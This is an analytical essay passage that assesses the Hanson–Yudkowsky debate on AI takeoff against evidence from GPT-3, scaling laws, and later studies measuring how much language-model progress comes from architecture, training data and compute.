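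GPT-3 did poorly on other tests. When asked whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, it did no better than chance. On a standard collection of language tests it scored 72, against 89 for the best specially trained system. It also struggled with everyday physics, such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. Its breadth was new, though, because one set of weights handled all these tasks, whereas DeepMind had to train a separate AlphaZero network for each game.

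GPT-3 also owed little to new design. OpenAI's GPT-2 had shown traces of the same abilities in 2019 with 1.5 billion weights. GPT-3 used nearly the same architecture with over a hundred times as many weights.

### The scaling laws and their correction

OpenAI had a reason to expect that size would pay. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and their colleagues reported that the average penalty on new text, L, falls along a smooth curve as the compute used in training, C, goes up:

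L ∝ C^(−0.05)

Ten times the compute multiplies the penalty by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, and halving the penalty would take about a million times the compute. Even small reductions in the penalty turned out to go with large gains in what a network could do. Kaplan's group also worked out how to divide additional compute between a larger network and more text, and their formula favoured the larger network. With ten times the compute, a developer following it would use about 5.4 times as many weights and only 1.9 times as much text.

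In March 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and his colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 networks and found that, contrary to this advice, weights and text should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per weight. Hoffmann's group traced part of the difference to the step size in training, which Kaplan's group had reduced on the same fixed schedule regardless of how much text a network was trained on.

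GPT-3 makes a good worked example. Training takes about six calculations per weight per token, so GPT-3 used

6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.15 × 10²³

calculations. At 20 tokens per weight, a network with N weights costs 6 × N × 20N, or 120N². Setting this equal to GPT-3's budget gives an N of about 51 billion and a text of about one trillion tokens. The same compute would have been better spent on a network less than a third the size that read more than three times as much.

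DeepMind checked the result by building such a network. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about as much compute as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, with 280 billion weights and 300 billion tokens. On an exam covering 57 subjects, Chinchilla got 67.6% right and Gopher 60.0%.

Both laws describe networks of one general architecture, so they can't show how much the architecture contributed. They do offer evidence about the two kinds of content. Kaplan's version implied that developers mostly needed more weights, and the correction implied that they had been training their networks on too little text.

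### Counting the bytes

Arguments that language models support one side or the other usually start from a comparison of sizes. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's program nanoGPT defines a language model in about 300 lines of code and trains it with about 300 more.

| Part | Amount | Approximate size |
|---|---|---|
| Program that defines and trains the network | 600 lines | 30 kilobytes |
| GPT-3's weights, at two bytes each | 175 billion | 350 gigabytes |
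| Text that GPT-3 read | 300 billion tokens | 1.2 terabytes |

The weights take up more than ten million times as much space as the program. A person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about 5,000 years to finish the text.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued in *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011* over what a comparison like this would mean. Yudkowsky pointed out that the human genome holds about 750 megabytes, at least 90% of it probably junk, and that the remainder has to specify the whole body. He concluded that the brain is not very complicated compared with the Windows Vista operating system, and he called it a shock that something so simple could be so powerful (p. 444). Hanson replied that people who study the brain tend to call it the most complicated system they know, and that the real question was what made it good (p. 445). GPT-3 likewise has a tiny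 design and an enormous trained model, and their sizes alone don't show which of the two accounts for its ability.

The table also leaves out a good deal. Karpathy's 600 lines depend on software libraries with millions of lines and on chips whose design draws on a huge body of accumulated engineering. Training at GPT-3's scale needs further code to divide the work among thousands of processors. OpenAI's researchers also had to prepare the training data. They cut a web crawl from 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes, partly with a program trained to recognise pages resembling books, Wikipedia and articles that Reddit users had recommended.

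A short program can also be hard to find, and its length doesn't reflect the thousands of variants that researchers tried and abandoned. The figure for the weights, by contrast, is too high, since engineers have compressed networks of GPT-3's size to about half a byte per weight with little loss.

A byte count doesn't measure importance either. In early 2022 OpenAI adjusted its models using tens of thousands of examples, made up of answers that about 40 contractors had written or ranked. People then preferred answers from an adjusted model with 1.3 billion weights to answers from the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. The contractors' work would add almost nothing to the byte counts in the table, but it turned a text predictor into a model that followed instructions.

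### Renaming the tokens

The renaming test that Yudkowsky used against Cyc in 2008 replaces a program's English names with random symbols. GPT-3 has no such names to replace, because it receives each of the 50,257 tokens in its vocabulary as an arbitrary number.

The network first looks up the token's number in a table of weights, where each row holds 12,288 values. If "Paris" is number 800 and "apple" is number 9,000, an engineer can swap the two numbers along with rows 800 and 9,000, and every later calculation will come out the same. If she shuffles all the numbers before training begins, the network learns the new ones and should end up equally good. GPT-3 therefore passes the test, as Deep Blue would.

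If she swaps the numbers but leaves the rows alone, the network will produce nonsense about fruit and France. Hanson's objection about scrambled conversation applies to this version. It breaks the connection between the network and its input, and gives no evidence of what the network has learned.

The test was meant to show whether the structure is in the program or only in the mind of the person reading the English. Kenneth Li and his colleagues came close to answering this in 2022. They trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million games of Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's discs. Each game was a list of moves, with an arbitrary token for each of the 60 squares where a player can move. They didn't give the network a board or the rules, but it learned to suggest legal moves almost without error.

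Li's group then trained a second, small network to predict from the first one's internal numbers whether each square was empty, black or white. Its error rate was under 2% of squares, compared with about a quarter when the first network was untrained. When the researchers altered the internal numbers as if a disc had changed colour, the first network began predicting moves that were legal on the altered board. It had built a working model of the game from meaningless symbols, which Cyc's inference engine could not do.

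The same claim about apples is more contentious. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, two linguists, argued in 2020 that a system can't learn meaning from text alone. They imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands and learns the patterns in their messages well enough to impersonate one of them. The impersonation fails when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, because the octopus has never encountered a stick. The story is a fair warning about a learner that sees only small talk, but GPT-3's training text included many descriptions of sticks, bears and weapons. A network can learn much of how such things relate to one another from descriptions, even if it has never touched them. Yudkowsky's test identifies systems that lack those relations, and language models have them.

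### Who claimed what

In 2017 Yudkowsky had already written that reality was even further from Hanson's position than he was. In November 2021 he made the same claim about language models, saying that reality had proved "way to the further Eliezer side of Eliezer". He was unpleasantly surprised by how little architectural complexity a system needed before it started to generalise, and by how fast such systems improved with more compute.

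In the same passage, he conceded that he could now imagine developers scaling a system up to human level or somewhat beyond without recursive self-improvement, and machines staying for a while at interesting levels short of superintelligence. In 2008 he had said that such a route to human level would count somewhat against his view. He was therefore claiming that the evidence on simplicity supported him while conceding part of his case for recursive self-improvement, which had taken up most of his original argument.

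In his published conversations with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, also from late 2021, Yudkowsky said Hanson hadn't thought something like GPT-3 should exist, and had expected developers to train systems on many separate domains without much carrying over. He recalled telling Hanson that humans have a visual cortex and a cerebellar cortex but no "Car Design Cortex", and design cars anyway.

The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn looked for that argument while preparing *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 scoring of both men's predictions. Searches of the book for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" didn't turn it up. The word "cortex" does appear in the 2011 debate, where Yudkowsky mentioned the 52 major areas on each side of the cerebral cortex and said the design didn't look all that complicated (p. 444). This is close to the claim he later remembered, as is his guess that about ten insights were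 missing. He had also said that an AI able to do human-level research in biology would need a mind that could learn many other jobs.

None of these is quite a prediction that a simple design would generalise widely. 1a3orn observed that the remark about biology concerns breadth, and that a few insights needn't imply a simple machine, since rockets depend on a few basic principles and are still very complicated. Yudkowsky deserves some credit for arguing that a powerful general design could be small. But he expected the missing ingredient to be understanding, and did not predict that a plain network would start to generalise once it was big enough.

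In their 2021 exchange, Ngo asked Yudkowsky whether GPT-3 supported the views of Yudkowsky's critic Paul Christiano. Yudkowsky answered that it was some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, which seemed close to Christiano's, because Amodei had made something like an advance prediction. Amodei, who worked on both the scaling laws and GPT-3 at OpenAI and later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, had bet that larger networks would keep improving when many researchers expected the gains to taper off. Yudkowsky still doubted that enlarging the same design would be enough to reach human level.

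Others thought the claim of vindication misdescribed the debate. One LessWrong commenter called the success of deep learning mostly orthogonal to the line between Hanson and Yudkowsky, because it contradicted each of them in a different way. The objection is a good one, since their positions can be compared on at least two scales. On a scale from many specialised parts to one simple design, GPT-3 is even closer to the simple end than Yudkowsky's position, but on a scale from accumulated knowledge and hardware to clever algorithms, it is near Hanson's.

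A critic of Yudkowsky's forecasting record made a similar assessment in 2022. The critic wrote that Hanson had been too hopeful about Cyc and about the need for many different modules, but that his general view that compute and data are central was closer to correct. The critic thought it was no longer defensible to claim that a team with mid-2000s computers might find some deep insights and build an AI in a basement that took over the world. Another commenter was amazed that anyone could think ten years of deep learning had vindicated Hanson.

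Daniel Kokotajlo, who became known for forecasts of AI progress, extended the comparison with AlphaGo Zero to GPT-2 and GPT-3 in two comments under Yudkowsky's 2017 post. In 2020 he wrote that they fitted the pattern because an off-the-shelf design with a great deal of compute had beaten more specialised methods, then improved again just by being made larger. He was less sure that one project had pulled away from the others, since GPT-3 still trailed the best specialised systems on many tasks. A year later he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead.

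### What Hanson himself said

In *Foom update*, Hanson (2022) accepted that recent AI systems performed impressively on a very wide range of tasks, using fairly simple architectures and basic algorithms with enormous numbers of weights and very large datasets. He granted that they suggested "a substantial influence of architecture on system performance", though not obviously a larger one than in most earlier AI.

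Hanson thought the new systems offered little support for foom, because they had done practically no self-improvement and the best of them weren't much better than the second and third best. That week Meta had begun offering researchers the weights of a model the same size as GPT-3. He also didn't think the new systems were much evidence about whether brain emulations or human-designed AI would come first.

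After OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot built on a successor to GPT-3, Hanson (2023) wrote in *AI Risk Again* that it was an odd time to complain that new systems might have killed everyone. Chatbots, he argued, were especially unlike the self-improving agents with hidden intentions that people had warned about. A few days later he added a note about the suggestion that next-token predictors might match or surpass people if they had enough data and hardware. He didn't dispute this, but answered that it wouldn't be enough for foom, because the system would also need great skill at designing and testing new architectures, and even that wouldn't guarantee it.

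Hanson (2023), in *What are reasonable AI fears*, argued that very lumpy advances are rare, as are technologies that improve abilities broadly and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long. GPT-3's successors may be an example of a technology that improves abilities broadly, but several companies soon had such models. In July 2024, Shapira (2024), in *Robin Hanson & Liron Shapira Debate AI X-Risk*, described a two-hour argument in which he and Hanson revisited the 2008 debate in light of recent progress. Shapira, who holds roughly Yudkowsky's position, reported that Hanson still put the chance of catastrophe below 1%.

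Hanson's statements are hard to reconcile with the claim that he thought systems like GPT-3 were impossible, but he never explained why his earlier picture of many tools and hard-won detail allowed for them. In 2011 he cited Peter Norvig's dispute with Noam Chomsky, in which Norvig denied that any simple, elegant theory could capture language. Hanson took this to mean that there was "no key architecture" (p. 475). Norvig was right that language is full of messy detail, and GPT-3's weights contain a lot of it. But a fairly simple learning procedure learned that detail without a linguist's help, so Hanson's conclusion doesn't follow.

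### The 2023 scoring

1a3orn scored Hanson and Yudkowsky by asking whose views would have left a person less surprised by the fifteen years after their debate. The verdicts are listed below, with each prediction worded so that Yudkowsky takes the positive side.

| Prediction | 1a3orn's call |
|---|---|
| Cyc is not a promising approach | Yudkowsky, clearly |
| AI will arrive before brain emulations | Yudkowsky, by a little |
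| AIs won't easily exchange what they have learned | Hanson, clearly |
| Improvements in one project won't help others much | Hanson, clearly |
| Algorithms matter much more than compute | Hanson, clearly |
| Human content matters little beside the right architecture | Too unclear to call, perhaps slightly Hanson |
| A few big insights will be enough | Hanson, or Yudkowsky if it means that simple designs work |

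**Cyc.** Few readers disputed this judgment. 1a3orn noted that the company still has customers and that people can audit Cyc's conclusions step by step, which nobody can do with a neural network. One commenter defended hand-written knowledge as the only real path to machine intelligence, but Cyc has never shown the breadth that language models had even in 2020. Another thought Cyc counted against Hanson's broader position, because his admiration for it suggested that by "content" he meant skills that people would engineer one by one.

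Lenat's view that AI needed a great deal of knowledge has held up better than his plan to enter it by hand. When Yudkowsky said in 2011 that people had put lots of knowledge into Cyc and it hadn't taken off, Hanson answered that they evidently hadn't put in enough (p. 474). If each statement is ten tokens long, Cyc's 25 million statements amount to less than a thousandth of the text GPT-3 was trained on.

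Yudkowsky gets the point on emulations, because in 2023 no one was close to emulating a human brain and AI was advancing quickly. 1a3orn gave the point little weight because Hanson had thought emulations only slightly more likely to come first, and both men had been very unsure about dates.

1a3orn argued that people routinely swap learned content between AI systems. They reuse BERT's internal representations for new tasks, connect language models to image models, and merge two image generators by averaging their weights. Commenters disagreed with this more sharply than with any other part of the argument. They pointed out that developers mostly retrain from scratch, and several argued that nobody can combine what two independently trained language models have learned.

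Averaging two models works only when they descend from the same partly trained parent, because random starting weights put each network's neurons in an arbitrary order. Suppose one network has a neuron that responds to cats followed by one that responds to dogs, and a second network has them in the opposite order. The networks behave identically, but averaging their weights gives two neurons that each respond half to cats and half to dogs. Yudkowsky predicted almost exactly this problem in 2008 with his example of two AIs seeing an apple.

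Defenders of 1a3orn's call replied that researchers had found ways to join separately trained networks, and that hobbyists were already improving small models by training them on text written by GPT-4. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek used the second method to pass on much of its R1 model's reasoning skill to smaller models, including some from other companies, by training them on R1's written answers. This works because separately trained models can learn from each other's text, even though they can't directly use each other's weights. Hanson was therefore right that content would move between systems, though Yudkowsky was right that it wouldn't move in its raw form.

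A better transformer helps with speech, images and text, and 1a3orn called Hanson entirely correct about the sharing of improvements. One commenter objected that the original question was about changes an AI makes to itself. The objection has some force, since no system in 2023 was changing itself, but Yudkowsky had also expected competing projects to keep incompatible designs, and they didn't.

Another commenter asked how anyone could share improvements between GPT and the image generator Stable Diffusion. Early versions of Stable Diffusion contain a text-reading transformer that OpenAI had trained and published, so they reused both its design and its learned content. But OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, design and training data from its March 2023 report on the model, so sharing depends on what companies choose to disclose.

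**Compute.** Hanson had credited AI's successes largely to cheaper hardware. Yudkowsky, asked at the live debate about government projects, had said that AI was not a matter of throwing people or computers at the problem (p. 466). 1a3orn credited the success of AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, mainly to the graphics chips that let its designers train a much larger network within a week. The compute used in leading training runs then doubled about every six months until 2020.

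Some commenters defended Yudkowsky by arguing that researchers in 2008 could have got a long way on their own machines if they had been sent the papers on transformers, and that modern chips without the papers would have been less useful. The papers would have helped, but not enough to produce GPT-3. Training it would have taken about ten years on Roadrunner, the fastest supercomputer of 2008, and about 200,000 years on a good desktop.

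The other defence holds up better. It was that Yudkowsky's claim about desktops concerned running a mind, which takes much less computation than training one. Producing one token with GPT-3 takes about 350 billion calculations, which a 2008 desktop could do in roughly seven seconds if it had about ninety times the usual memory. Meta reported in February 2023 that a model with only 13 billion weights beat GPT-3 on most tests after training on a trillion tokens. 1a3orn correctly replied that small models were still much weaker than the largest ones, couldn't go on learning, and weren't the human-level minds Yudkowsky had been talking about. Still, finding good weights takes far more computation than using them, and that gap has favoured Yudkowsky's position since.

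In his conversations with Ngo, Yudkowsky argued that researchers needed huge amounts of compute because of their cognitive limitations, not because computer science requires it. He may be right, but nobody can test the claim until someone finds a method that needs far less compute, and a forecaster who relied on it in 2008 would have been badly wrong about the next fifteen years.

1a3orn thought that neither man could claim to have been right about the importance of human content. AlphaGo Zero favoured Yudkowsky, and AlphaStar's need for human games favoured Hanson. The better evidence was that the most general systems at the time had learned from a large fraction of everything people have written. Google's paper on its PaLM 2 model listed 18 people for the data, more than for the architecture, and developers argued over details such as whether code should make up 5% or 15% of the text. If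 language models matter more for future general AI than AlphaGo Zero does, 1a3orn would give Hanson a fraction of a point.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through a hundred little things, which matched 1a3orn's impression of the field. A commenter objected that the idea behind the transformer was very simple and that most of the difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 was compute. He was willing to bet that within two or three years somebody would match GPT-4's performance and efficiency with extremely simple code and at most two new insights.

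In December 2024, DeepSeek's V3 did better than the original GPT-4, probably with about a sixth of the compute. DeepSeek credited a collection of refinements, which is closer to Altman's hundred little things than to two insights. They included a network divided into specialised parts that are mostly idle, a compressed form of attention, and arithmetic with fewer digits.

In reply to the commenter, 1a3orn divided the question into several. Many people in many places had made the improvements, which favours Hanson, but the finished design may well turn out to be elegant, which favours Yudkowsky. Whether progress was "incremental" was ambiguous. Separating these questions is the most useful part of the exercise, because much of the dispute over who won comes from treating them as one.

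1a3orn concluded that Hanson had done a little better overall, though a reader who weighted Cyc very heavily might call it a tie. 1a3orn attributed Hanson's success to his reliance on ideas from economics that had already led to good predictions elsewhere. One commenter who had read the same book thought Yudkowsky did better, despite his serious but repairable mistake of dismissing large, simple neural networks. Another suggested that if informed people still can't agree on how a prediction turned out after the event, it may never have been a forecast.

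### How the two claims came out

Claim (a), that a modest number of insights would be enough to specify the general design of a mind, did well. A reasonable list for GPT-3 contains seven ideas:

- computing slopes back through many layers,
- predicting the next token,
- cutting words into pieces,
- attention, which lets each token draw on the earlier ones,
- passing each layer's input forward unchanged,
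- keeping each layer's numbers within a steady range, and
- adapting the step size for each weight.

Another author might count five insights or twelve, but not a thousand, so Yudkowsky's guess of ten was about the right size, at least for a machine that picks up broad competence from text. GPT-3 was not a complete mind, since it couldn't retain what it learned from experience or carry out long projects. How many insights those abilities need was still an open question in 2023.

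The origin of the ideas is less favourable to Yudkowsky. Several were already decades old in 2011. Attention came from researchers in Montreal working on translation, passing a layer's input forward unchanged came from Microsoft's work on images, and a team at Google assembled the transformer in 2017. All three groups published their work. As Hanson would have expected, the new architecture mostly rearranged familiar parts, although the arrangement mattered a great deal.

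Claim (b), that a capable mind needs a vast stock of content, did even better. Every system that came near general ability in these years had billions of weights and was trained on a large share of the written record. Hanson had said in 2011 that a machine in a basement would stay far behind people unless it had an almost inconceivable advantage in learning or could somehow inherit what was in their heads (p. 443), and training on text is a way of inheriting it.

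The belief that acquiring the content would be slow proved wrong. Cyc's staff had been entering knowledge since 1984, but engineers at the chip company NVIDIA estimated in 2021 that about a thousand of its processors could train a network of GPT-3's size in 34 days. For written knowledge, GPT-3 provided the evidence against the "world-wrecking assumption" that Yudkowsky had proposed watching for in 2017. No takeoff followed in the next three years, so learning quickly from text was evidently not enough by itself to cause one.

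GPT-3 started with random weights, understood no words, and acquired what understanding it had by reading. This matched neither Lenat's plan, which put knowledge before reading, nor Yudkowsky's, which put understanding before reading.

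## How much of a language model's ability comes from design, data and computing power

The sizes of GPT-3's program and training text can't show how well a different program or text would have done. Since about 2024, researchers have tested this by holding two of the three ingredients (design, text and compute) fixed, varying the third, and comparing the resulting models.

Researchers usually express the gain from a new method as a multiple of compute. If a network needs 100 units of compute to reach some score with an old method and 25 with a new one, the new method is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute. Researchers can then compare it in the same unit with the gains from better text or a bigger budget.

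Researchers can compare two methods fairly only if they tune both equally well, because a good design trained with the wrong step size can look several times worse than it is. They can compare two designs trained on the same text by how well each predicts more of that text. This test doesn't work for comparing two collections of text, because a network trained on textbooks will predict web pages badly whatever else it can do. Experiments on data therefore use exams instead.

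### Changing the design

Before the transformer, the leading language models were recurrent networks, mostly LSTMs, which date from 1997. An LSTM reads one token at a time and keeps a running summary in a fixed-size memory, while a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained both kinds on the same web text. Their networks were small, with 1.6 million to 29 million weights, and they tuned the step size separately for each design.

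Nobody can predict text perfectly, so part of the penalty is unavoidable. Gundlach's group estimated that part at 1.9. The excess above it fell as compute, C, went up:

transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The exponents matter most here because they make the LSTM fall further behind the transformer with each improvement. Cutting the excess by a tenth takes about 3.1 times as much compute for the transformer and about 4.8 times as much for the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times the transformer's compute to reach an excess of 3.4, and 29 times to reach 2.5.

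The researchers also took a modern transformer and reversed four refinements made since 2017, including a newer way of encoding each token's position. The exponent changed only slightly, from 0.093 to 0.089. Most of the individual refinements they tested improved efficiency by less than a factor of two, and the gains overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains since the LSTM gives a factor of 21.7, but a network with all the changes was only 7.9 times as efficient.

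Recurrent designs have since recovered. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) introduced a *state-space model*. Like earlier recurrent networks, it keeps a memory of fixed size, but chips can compute the updates in parallel. Trained on the same text, it matched a strong transformer at sizes up to about 1.3 billion weights. Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues (2024) at NVIDIA repeated the comparison with about eight billion weights in *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models*. They used MMLU, the 57-subject exam on which Chinchilla had beaten Gopher, and five tests of everyday reasoning and simple science.

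| Text read | MMLU, transformer | MMLU, Mamba-2 | Other five tests, transformer | Other five tests, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 trillion tokens | 46.3% | 29.2% | 67.9% | 68.6% |
| 3.5 trillion tokens | 50.1% | 48.7% | 68.1% | 70.6% |

After training on 1.1 trillion tokens, Mamba-2, which does not use attention, trailed the transformer by 17 points on the exam. With about three times as much text and compute, the gap shrank to less than two points. A comparison made only at the smaller scale would have suggested that attention was essential for the exam. The larger runs also used different step sizes, so the extra text may not account for all of the improvement. However long it trained, Mamba-2 still had trouble looking up a number in a phone book supplied in the prompt, as expected of a model whose memory has a fixed size. Waleffe's group then built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers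 and four attention layers, which beat the transformer on all 12 of their standard tests, by 2.65 points on average.

The largest controlled test so far is from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes its models' training data and code. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced three-quarters of the attention layers in the institute's seven-billion-weight model Olmo 3 with recurrent layers and trained the hybrid on up to six trillion tokens. It reached the same penalty as Olmo 3 after 35% fewer tokens and the same MMLU score after 49% fewer, so the change of design had the same effect as about 1.5 or 2 times as much training data, depending on the test. At the end of pretraining the hybrid was 2.5 points worse at code, but this deficit disappeared after further training on selected data.

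Merrill and colleagues attribute the gain to what each kind of layer can represent. Attention is good at copying and recall but poor at tracking something that changes step by step, such as the value of a variable as a program runs. Recurrent layers have the opposite strengths. They proved that a model with both kinds of layer can solve some problems related to running code that neither kind can solve alone.

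*xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compares transformers with xLSTM, a modern revision of the LSTM. When each design had the best balance of network size and training text for its computing budget, performance depended on the number of weights in nearly the same way for both. The xLSTM networks did better because the same budget could train a larger network. If that holds generally, a good design helps partly by reducing the computing power needed to learn the same content.

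These comparisons probably understate how much design matters, because they mostly cover designs that worked in small trials. Researchers seldom spend millions of dollars scaling up one that failed. A network without any good way of passing information between distant words would do far worse than any of the designs compared.

### Changing the text

The best-known experiment on data fixes the network and the training procedure and invites people to compete to choose the best training text. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) assembled 240 trillion tokens of web pages and ran 416 baseline experiments. Their main score averages 22 tests, scaled so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100.

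A network of seven billion weights scored between 34.2 and 36.9 when trained on 138 billion tokens from one of four well-known public datasets. Li's group then tried filters that keep only the most promising pages. One of the simplest did best. It learns from examples of good pages and random ones, then scores each page by its words and pairs of neighbouring words. The choice of good examples made a large difference. The network scored 35.7 when these examples came from Wikipedia, and 41.0 when they were a mixture of written instructions with answers and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms.

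The gap was wider on MMLU. When trained on 280 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu, another carefully filtered collection, the network got 37.3% right. When trained on the same amount of text from Li and colleagues' own collection, it got 50.8%, five points more than Meta's Llama 2 model of the same size, which was trained with seven times the compute. Leaked exam questions in the web pages don't seem to explain the improvement, since the score didn't fall when the researchers removed the overlaps they could find.

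Some results were surprising. Adding Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved the weaker web collections but made the best one slightly worse. Human judgements of a page's quality poorly predicted its value for training. The ranking of datasets changed little with model size, so researchers can test most ideas about data on models with a few hundred million weights.

These experiments show that content matters a great deal, though they only partly support Hanson's view. Millions of people wrote the pages, as he would expect, but the gain came from a filter simple enough to describe in a sentence, which a laboratory could find by itself and keep secret. Progress in data can therefore come in large jumps and be confined to one laboratory, just as progress in design can.

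### How fast the compute requirement falls

If methods keep improving, training a model to a given level of ability should take less computing power every year. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated from published results for 230 models that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance had halved about every eight months, falling by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. It attributed a factor of about seven to the transformer. Because these gains multiply, their shares have to be calculated with logarithms, which puts the transformer's share at about 20% (log 7 / log 22,000).

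Such estimates have to separate better methods from bigger budgets, but laboratories that spend more also tend to have better methods. The economist Parker Whitfill argued that this could make progress look much faster than it was, perhaps nine times faster.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried a different route. They put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 tests that covered different periods. They then needed two slopes:

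- Within a family of Llama models that share a recipe, capability rose by 0.168 for every 2.7-fold increase in compute.
- Among leading models, capability at a fixed amount of compute rose by 0.297 a year.

A year of better methods therefore equalled 0.297 / 0.168, or 1.77, of those 2.7-fold steps, a factor of about six. The estimate depends on the model family used. The slopes for the first two Llama generations give factors of five and four, and the slope for Llama 3.1 gives 20. The data are consistent with anything from no progress to a 50-fold gain per year.

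In Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress*, Anson Ho, who worked on both estimates, says his best guess is that methods become ten times as efficient each year once training after pretraining is included, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between two and 50. He finds his number suspicious because it implies that DeepSeek-V3's methods are about a million times as efficient as those of GPT-2, a fairly similar network released almost six years earlier. He thinks two explanations are each partly right, that old inventions become more valuable as budgets grow and that most of the gain comes from better data.

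### Splitting one total

Gundlach's group tested the first explanation by extending their measured curves to about 1.3 × 10²² calculations, the amount used to train a notable 2023 model. They estimated that training had become about 3,360 times as efficient since the LSTM.

| Change | Factor | Share of the gain, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to an early transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Dividing compute better between weights and text | 3.7 | 16% |
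| Smaller refinements | 2.6 | 12% |

The factors multiply to the total, apart from rounding. The correction to how computing power is divided between weights and training text came with Chinchilla.

For the smallest networks in the experiments, all the tested changes together gave a factor of only 7.9. The refinements help by about the same factor at any size, but the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute. Given the two exponents, it grows as C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or roughly C^0.39, where C is now the transformer's compute. A tenfold increase in compute multiplies the advantage by about 2.4, and a millionfold increase by about 210.

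The shares therefore depend on the size of the run, even when the inventions are the same. If the refinements are always worth a factor of 2.6, they supply 31% of the combined gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, in a small run where the transformer is worth a factor of eight. In a larger run where the transformer is worth a factor of 352, they supply 14%.

This also explains why Ho's first study credited the transformer with a fifth of the progress and Gundlach's with nearly three-quarters. Ho's study gave the transformer a fixed multiplier, while Gundlach's let the multiplier grow and so found that much of the apparent yearly progress came from using more compute with a 2017 invention. Whether there is any progress at all can depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculated that a series of ever-larger models in the style of the early 2020s would improve by about 63% a year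 against an LSTM, but not at all against an ordinary transformer trained with the same compute.

The figure of 352 is much less certain than the measurements behind it. The LSTM experiments stopped at about 10¹⁷ calculations, so the estimate extrapolates the curves by about five orders of magnitude. If the difference between the exponents is off by up to a quarter, the total could be anywhere from 485 to about 36,000, rather than 3,360. Researchers have also spent years learning to scale transformers well but have done little of this work for LSTMs. The gap does widen within the measured range, though, and an earlier study of speech recognition found the same thing.

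The finding partly supports both sides of the 2008 debate. One insight accounted for most of the measured gain, as Yudkowsky would expect, but it helped little without a great deal of compute. A small team with a small budget might have tested the transformer and seen only a modest improvement.

### Better text or better design

Gundlach's method can't measure gains from better data, because every network in the experiment trains on the same text. Beren Millidge's *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) argues that most of the progress has come from better data. His main example is Qwen3, a 2025 model from the Chinese company Alibaba, whose architecture and training he describes as practically identical to those of Llama 2 from 2023. Qwen3 is much better, and he attributes nearly all of the difference to text that its developers chose, and often generated, to teach the abilities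 they wanted.

He compares this to giving the same exam to a child who has wandered in from the jungle and a child whose parents have drilled her for it since birth. The drilled child scores higher even if both are equally gifted. Llama 2 probably knows more about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. Some of the measured progress may therefore be limited to the kinds of task that people test.

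Millidge also noted that two companies supplying data to AI laboratories, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion. Much of that money went to doctors, scientists and other experts who wrote questions and worked answers. He called this a return to the era of expert systems, when programmers wrote down specialists' rules by hand. The work does resemble Cyc, though a network can generalise from worked examples in a way that Cyc's inference engine couldn't. Millidge took the need for so much expert effort as a sign that current systems lack the core ability to learn, which made him expect general AI somewhat later.

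Millidge admitted that he was offering experience rather than detailed evidence, and proposed a test: training old and new designs on both old and new text. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) ran a version of it in *pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained networks on the combinations, using up to 10¹⁹ calculations. They then scored the networks on ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice tests. The newest text was worth a factor of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe a factor of 3.7.

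The result supports Millidge, but the choice of years favours data over design. The oldest recipe tested was GPT-2's, which already used a transformer, so the experiment left out the largest change in design. The networks were also small, and several recent design refinements mainly help large ones. Patel and Han suspect that data quality matters more for small networks because they have little capacity to waste on bad data.

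The two gains together are also smaller than the headline figures suggest. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of about 44, but measured together they came to 1.57 times a year, or about 15 times over six years. Patel and Han found that the two kinds of improvement contributed almost independently to the test scores. However, 2025 methods need only a fifteenth of the compute to match the 2019 result, and improvements may help less in such small runs.

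The Pile, a collection from around 2020, did worse than the 2019 text, probably because it included patents, legal opinions and computer code, which don't help much with simple questions in ordinary English. It might have done better than the 2019 text on a programming test.

Patel and Han also warn that counting compute undervalues work on design, much of which has made larger runs possible. Without it, training may become unstable or run out of memory. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of long prompts. In principle, the original transformer could handle a prompt of any length, but long ones needed too much memory to be practical. Engineers reduced the memory needed but lost some quality, and later changes recovered most of it. An experiment with short texts and a fixed budget would show almost no gain from that work.

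### Facts and procedures

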